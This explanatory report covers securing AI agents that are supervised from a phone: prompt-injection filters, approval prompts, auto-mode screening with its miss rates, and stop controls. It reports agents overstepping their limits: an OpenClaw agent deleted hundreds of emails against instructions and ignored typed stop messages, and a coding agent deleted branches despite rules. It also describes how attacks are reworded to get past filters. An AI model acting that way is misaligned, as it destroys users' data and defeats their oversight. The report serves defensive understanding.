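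Content filters vary more in effectiveness. In the coding test, Anthropic's filter cut successful attacks on Fable 5.1 by more than three-quarters. In computer use, it made no measurable difference, but only two attacks had succeeded without it, so there was little to improve. Earlier results show how much filter quality matters. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 in the browser, the old safeguards reduced successful attacks only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones reduced them to 1.4%.

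Attackers can reword their text until it passes the filter. For this reason, Anthropic warns that testing with a fixed set of known attacks can create a false sense of security. Auto mode should be harder to beat because an attack has to pass the filter and then a separate check on the resulting action. The clean browser result supports this, but Anthropic's report doesn't separate the effects of the two layers.

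Filtering an agent's memory can make it both safer and more useful. Zhang and colleagues built a filter that decides whether a saved fact is appropriate for the current task. On OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, it reduced leaks of information between different parts of the user's life from 27.0% to 3.5%. The agent's score on a test of useful recall rose slightly, from 38.9 to 40.8. This is more encouraging than the file protection in the OpenClaw study, which blocked nearly everything. But the filter only controls which memories the agent uses, so it can't stop a malicious skill from running its code.

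Limits on outgoing traffic can stop a leak even if the attack goes undetected. Cowork's sandbox, for example, can connect only to approved sites. OpenAI's Safe Url check is for cases where someone has tricked ChatGPT into sending conversation data to a third party. According to Blockchain News, it either shows the user the data that would be sent and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

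This design is sensible, but Cowork's list of approved sites doesn't cover the browser or connectors. The translator needs her email connector to send the spreadsheet, so if hostile text changed the recipient, the file would leave through a channel she had approved. Limiting outgoing data also doesn't prevent the agent from deleting a folder, and a confirmation prompt helps only if she reads it carefully.

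The most ambitious defence separates trusted instructions from untrusted text. Geambasu and colleagues describe two research systems that do this, CaMeL and Conseca. CaMeL turns the user's request into a short program before the agent reads any outside material. Conseca generates rules about which tools the agent may use for that request. An email can then supply information, such as a date, but can't add a tool that the original plan left out.

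This should block some attacks more reliably than asking a model to ignore suspicious text. The OpenClaw results are consistent with that, since written safety rules helped much less than a check when the agent acted. But like any limit fixed in advance, the plan may be too strict or too loose. Geambasu and colleagues add that the plan is fragile because a model writes it in seconds and nobody tests it.

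For the translator, the plan could let the agent read each ticket, copy its date and fare into the spreadsheet, and email the result only to her accountant. A hostile ticket could still contain a false fare, and the agent would enter it.

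## Approving and stopping work from a phone

A malicious ticket or a misreading can lead the agent to attempt something the translator never wanted. She can refuse if it asks first, and may be able to stop it if she notices in time, but on the train she has to do both on a small screen.

### What reaches the phone

Codex shows her much more of the work than Dispatch does. As of May 2026, Codex sent approval prompts and live updates such as screenshots and file changes, so she could see a fare entered in the wrong column and correct it straight away. As of August, Dispatch notifies her when the task is done or Claude needs her approval, but it leaves out most of the steps, so she could find the misplaced fare only by checking the result.

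Live output helps only if she is watching it, and some of it suits programmers better than her. A diff shows changes to code clearly, but most spreadsheet files aren't plain text, so she would need a screenshot or a list of the new rows. Dispatch has an advantage here because she can open the finished file on her phone.

Anthropic warned Remote Control users in May that Focus modes and notification summaries can delay or suppress notifications on an iPhone, and that battery saving can delay them on Android. Users can ask in their request to be notified, for example when the spreadsheet is ready to check. If a Codex approval prompt doesn't appear, OpenAI suggests checking that both devices use the same account, then scanning the QR code again or restarting setup from the computer. A user who is away from the computer can only do the account check.

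### What she needs to know before approving

To judge a request, the user needs to know what the agent will do, what it will act on, what led it to ask, and whether she can undo the result. A notice such as "Claude wants to send an email" leaves out most of this. She needs to see the recipient's full address, the message and the attachment itself, because the file name alone wouldn't distinguish the current accounts from the March copy.

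Even a complete description of a command may not show what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files, 31 of which involved prompts that showed a command but not its effect on the files. A short command can run a long script, so a prompt that fits on a phone screen can omit nearly all the important details.

The steps that led to a request are even harder to fit on the screen. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies the raw invoices into a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, so the user can spot the problem only by knowing how the agent made the file.

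They tested four kinds of prompt on 80 volunteers, with 20 people per version. Each person judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact action and target | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The above, plus the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
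| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

People clearly made better decisions when they had more information, but they took about twice as long. The benefit of spelling out the consequence is less certain, because the difference between that version and the full log could be due to chance. Even with the best version, people approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe requests.

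A phone can show more than a short notice. *AgentClick* (2026) describes a tool that lets someone with OpenClaw on a Mac mini open a full email draft in the phone's browser, edit it and then confirm. This would suit the translator, who could correct a wrong address instead of refusing and explaining. If a product offers only yes or no, she should refuse anything she can't inspect and tell the agent why, because otherwise it may look for another way to do the same thing.

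### How carefully people check

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier Anthropic post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93%. These rates don't prove that users are careless, since most requests are harmless. But users reject 39% of the plans Claude shows them before it starts work, which suggests that they engage more with a plan for the whole job than with individual commands. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste more than caution.

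In a more direct test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

The testers weren't working on their own projects, and Anthropic was arguing for asking users less often. The translator would presumably check a request more carefully if it involved her own accounts. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss, because the testers had equally little to lose throughout.

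People can also feel attentive and still miss the problem. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, then watched 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's code contained a fault that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants often missed these faults while feeling highly confident, but readily noticed a problem when a check visibly failed. An invented train fare would likewise cause no visible failure.

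Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied 113 people more like the translator, none of whom worked in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of email and travel. Seven of its 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those actions, on average. Some approvals may have been sensible, such as letting the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which 88% did. But 35% also let it read private messages.

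None of these studies reports separate results for phones. Dissanayake and colleagues recorded keyboard and cursor activity, so their participants were at computers, and Anthropic tested people in a coding environment. A phone might make people more careless, because it shows less and they use it while doing other things, or more careful, if prompts are rare and concern their own email. Finding out would require a study that gives people the same requests on both devices.

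### Asking, standing permission and automatic screening

The translator can have the agent ask every time, give standing permission for certain actions, or let another model screen each action.

**Asking every time** keeps every decision with her. But updating one spreadsheet can take a dozen tool calls, and if she had to answer a dozen prompts on a crowded train, she would soon get tired and tap yes without reading. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make these decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue instead of preference. A product that learns from her taps could therefore wrongly infer that she wants those actions approved.

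**Standing permission** avoids repeated approval prompts, but the user has to grant it before seeing the specific action, and it may cover more than they realise. Permission to run Python sounds narrow, but a Python program can do almost anything on the computer. Anthropic found that 62% of Claude Code users had at some point either turned prompts off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands.

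Rules can also fail to stop an agent. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) reconstructs 30 public incidents with coding agents. In one, a programmer had set rules against deleting branches (separate lines of work on the same code) and confirmed that the rules were active, but the agent twice deleted a branch. In 17 of the incidents, the control worked as its developers had built it, but the user couldn't see what it covered or which part of the agent enforced it. Yan chose well-documented incidents, so these numbers don't show how common such failures are.

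A sandbox can make standing permission safer by limiting what an approved command can reach. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that automatically approving commands inside a sandbox cut Claude Code's permission prompts by 84%. The safety of this approach depends on the sandbox having the right limits.

In Yan's study of everyday tasks, plain-language rules did not stop people from approving excessive actions. One group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of excessive actions, a smaller share than people who had no rules and decided on each action individually.

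**Automatic screening** is now the usual arrangement for Claude users. Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual plans in August, and said on 22 October that it would do the same in most Claude apps the following week. In this mode, a separate model checks risky types of action before they run. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, so those can't influence its decision. If it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval.

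The published error rates vary widely with the test.

| Test of auto mode | Dangerous actions missed |
|---|---|
| 52 real cases in which Claude went too far (Anthropic, earlier version) | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data (Anthropic, earlier version) | 5.7% |
| The 1,053 dangerous commands shown to testers (August 2026) | 11% |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (August 2026) | 7% |
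| 128 deliberately ambiguous cases (independent test) | 81% |

The last figure comes from Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* and partly reflects the test's focus on requests where the user's permission was unclear. Claude also made many of the risky changes by editing project files, which auto mode allows without a check by the screening model. Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own results. When the model missed a risky action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. Wrongful blocks were much rarer, at 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

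The main objection is that one fallible model is checking another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, warns in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era* (2026) that this can produce "nested black boxes". He supports using models to check one another, but wants the controls on what a model can access and do to be outside the model.

For routine actions, screening still looks better than frequent prompts. In Anthropic's test, the testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%. Sending doubtful cases to the user is also unreliable. In Yan's everyday-tasks study, another group used a model that asked them about all seven excessive actions, and they approved 46% of them.

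The translator would do best to give standing permission for harmless steps in one folder, require a prompt for the few actions she can't reverse, and leave screening on for the rest. Auto mode may not ask before sending her email. In July, Anthropic promised Cowork users that nothing would go out without their approval, but its October announcement says only that safe actions go ahead and risky ones don't. She can write "draft the email and wait for me", but the model might not follow that instruction, so turning off the email connector is a firmer guarantee.

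### Ten actions in the spreadsheet task

*Task-State Governance* (2026) distinguishes actions that a program can reverse from those that can only be made up for with a second action, such as sending a correction after a mistaken message. Other actions, such as a completed payment, are permanent. It also matters whether the phone can show everything the user needs to know to decide whether to approve or stop an action.

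Suppose the translator leaves her email connector on so the agent can finish the whole job. She could sort its possible actions like this:

| Action | When to decide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| List the files in the Accounts folder | Allow in advance | It changes nothing |
| Read last week's tickets | Allow in advance | The task requires it |
| Save a dated backup of the spreadsheet | Allow in advance | It makes later mistakes easier to repair |
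| Add the tickets to a working copy | Allow in advance | She can discard the copy |
| Search her mailbox for a missing ticket | Confirm on the phone | The model may read unrelated messages |
| Change a fare she entered earlier | Confirm on the phone | The old and new figures fit on the screen |
| Email the spreadsheet to her accountant | Confirm on the phone | She can't take it back, but can check the address and open the file |
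| Permanently delete the ticket PDFs | Wait for the computer | They may be her only receipts |
| Pay the accountant's invoice | Wait for the computer | She should compare the bank details with earlier invoices |
| Connect another folder | Wait for the computer | It would widen access for later tasks too |

The email is the hardest to decide on. If the app doesn't let her open the attachment, she should leave the email until she gets home as well. A delay of a few hours does little harm, but sending the wrong accounts could take days to correct.

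She can't set all these rules exactly in every product, so she will have to write some as instructions. The sorting still reduces her decisions on the train from ten to at most three.

### Stopping a task midway

In February 2026, Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, asked OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete and to do nothing until she told it to, but it started deleting emails anyway. In her account, reproduced by Willison (2026), Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her Mac mini "like I was defusing a bomb". The screenshot shows her sending messages such as "Stop don't do anything" while the agent carried on. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

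Yue explained that her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the program shortens a long conversation to fit within the model's limits, and that her instruction to wait was lost. This explains why the deletions began, but not why her later messages failed to stop them. A typed "stop" is normally sent to the model as another message, which the model may not process until the current step ends and may not follow. A proper stop control halts the agent loop directly, so it works regardless of the model's response.

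Nadella argues for such a control in his October essay. He wants an authorised person to be able to halt a model at any point in a task, and compares this to an emergency brake. The essay is about companies, but Yue's experience is a good argument for the same rule at home. She was the authorised person and was holding a connected phone, yet the only stop control that worked was in another room.

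The translator should therefore use the app's stop button, if it has one, before she tries messaging the agent. In Remote Control, as of May, she could also send the `/exit` command from her phone, which should close the session. OpenAI said that month that Codex users could "steer active work" from their phones, but its setup guide didn't describe a separate stop control. She should test whatever her product offers on a harmless task while sitting at the Mac mini. If it fails while she is away, her next best option is to ask someone at home to close the program. Removing the phone's access may leave the task running.

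A stop control helps only once the user knows something is wrong. None of the reports on the 30 coding-agent incidents describes anyone noticing the problem before the action began, and in 16 incidents the person noticed only after the damage. Yan also found that stopping an agent often prevented the next step but did not leave the person with files they could trust. He recommends that products show the result of a stop, which would be particularly useful on a phone.

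A stopped task could leave the translator's spreadsheet with only five of the eight tickets. Before she sends the request again, she should ask the agent which rows it added, whether it saved the file and whether it sent anything, then check its answer against the spreadsheet and her sent email. Recovery is much easier if the agent works on a copy and replaces the original only after she approves the finished version, because she can delete a half-finished copy and start again.

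Losing signal is a bigger problem when stopping a task than when approving one. If an email needs approval while the user is in a tunnel, it usually goes out late. But if the user tries to stop a task there, the agent keeps working until the command gets through. Yue's messages in the screenshot run from 6:00 to 6:03 pm, so losing signal for a few minutes could have delayed all of them.

A delayed notice can also make a reasonable design unsafe. In the everyday-tasks study, Yan suggests that an agent could start a short countdown before a reversible action and go ahead unless the user cancels. This would reduce prompts, but the notice might reach a phone after the countdown ends. The approach would suit adding a row to a working copy much better than sending an email.

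No stop control can recall an email that has reached the accountant's mailbox. She can send a correction and ask the accountant to delete the first message, but he may already have read it or passed it on. She might get a mistaken payment back, depending on the bank or the recipient. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep working over long periods, found that very few systems could undo an outside effect such as a payment or deletion. For these actions, the approval prompt may be her last chance to prevent the mistake.
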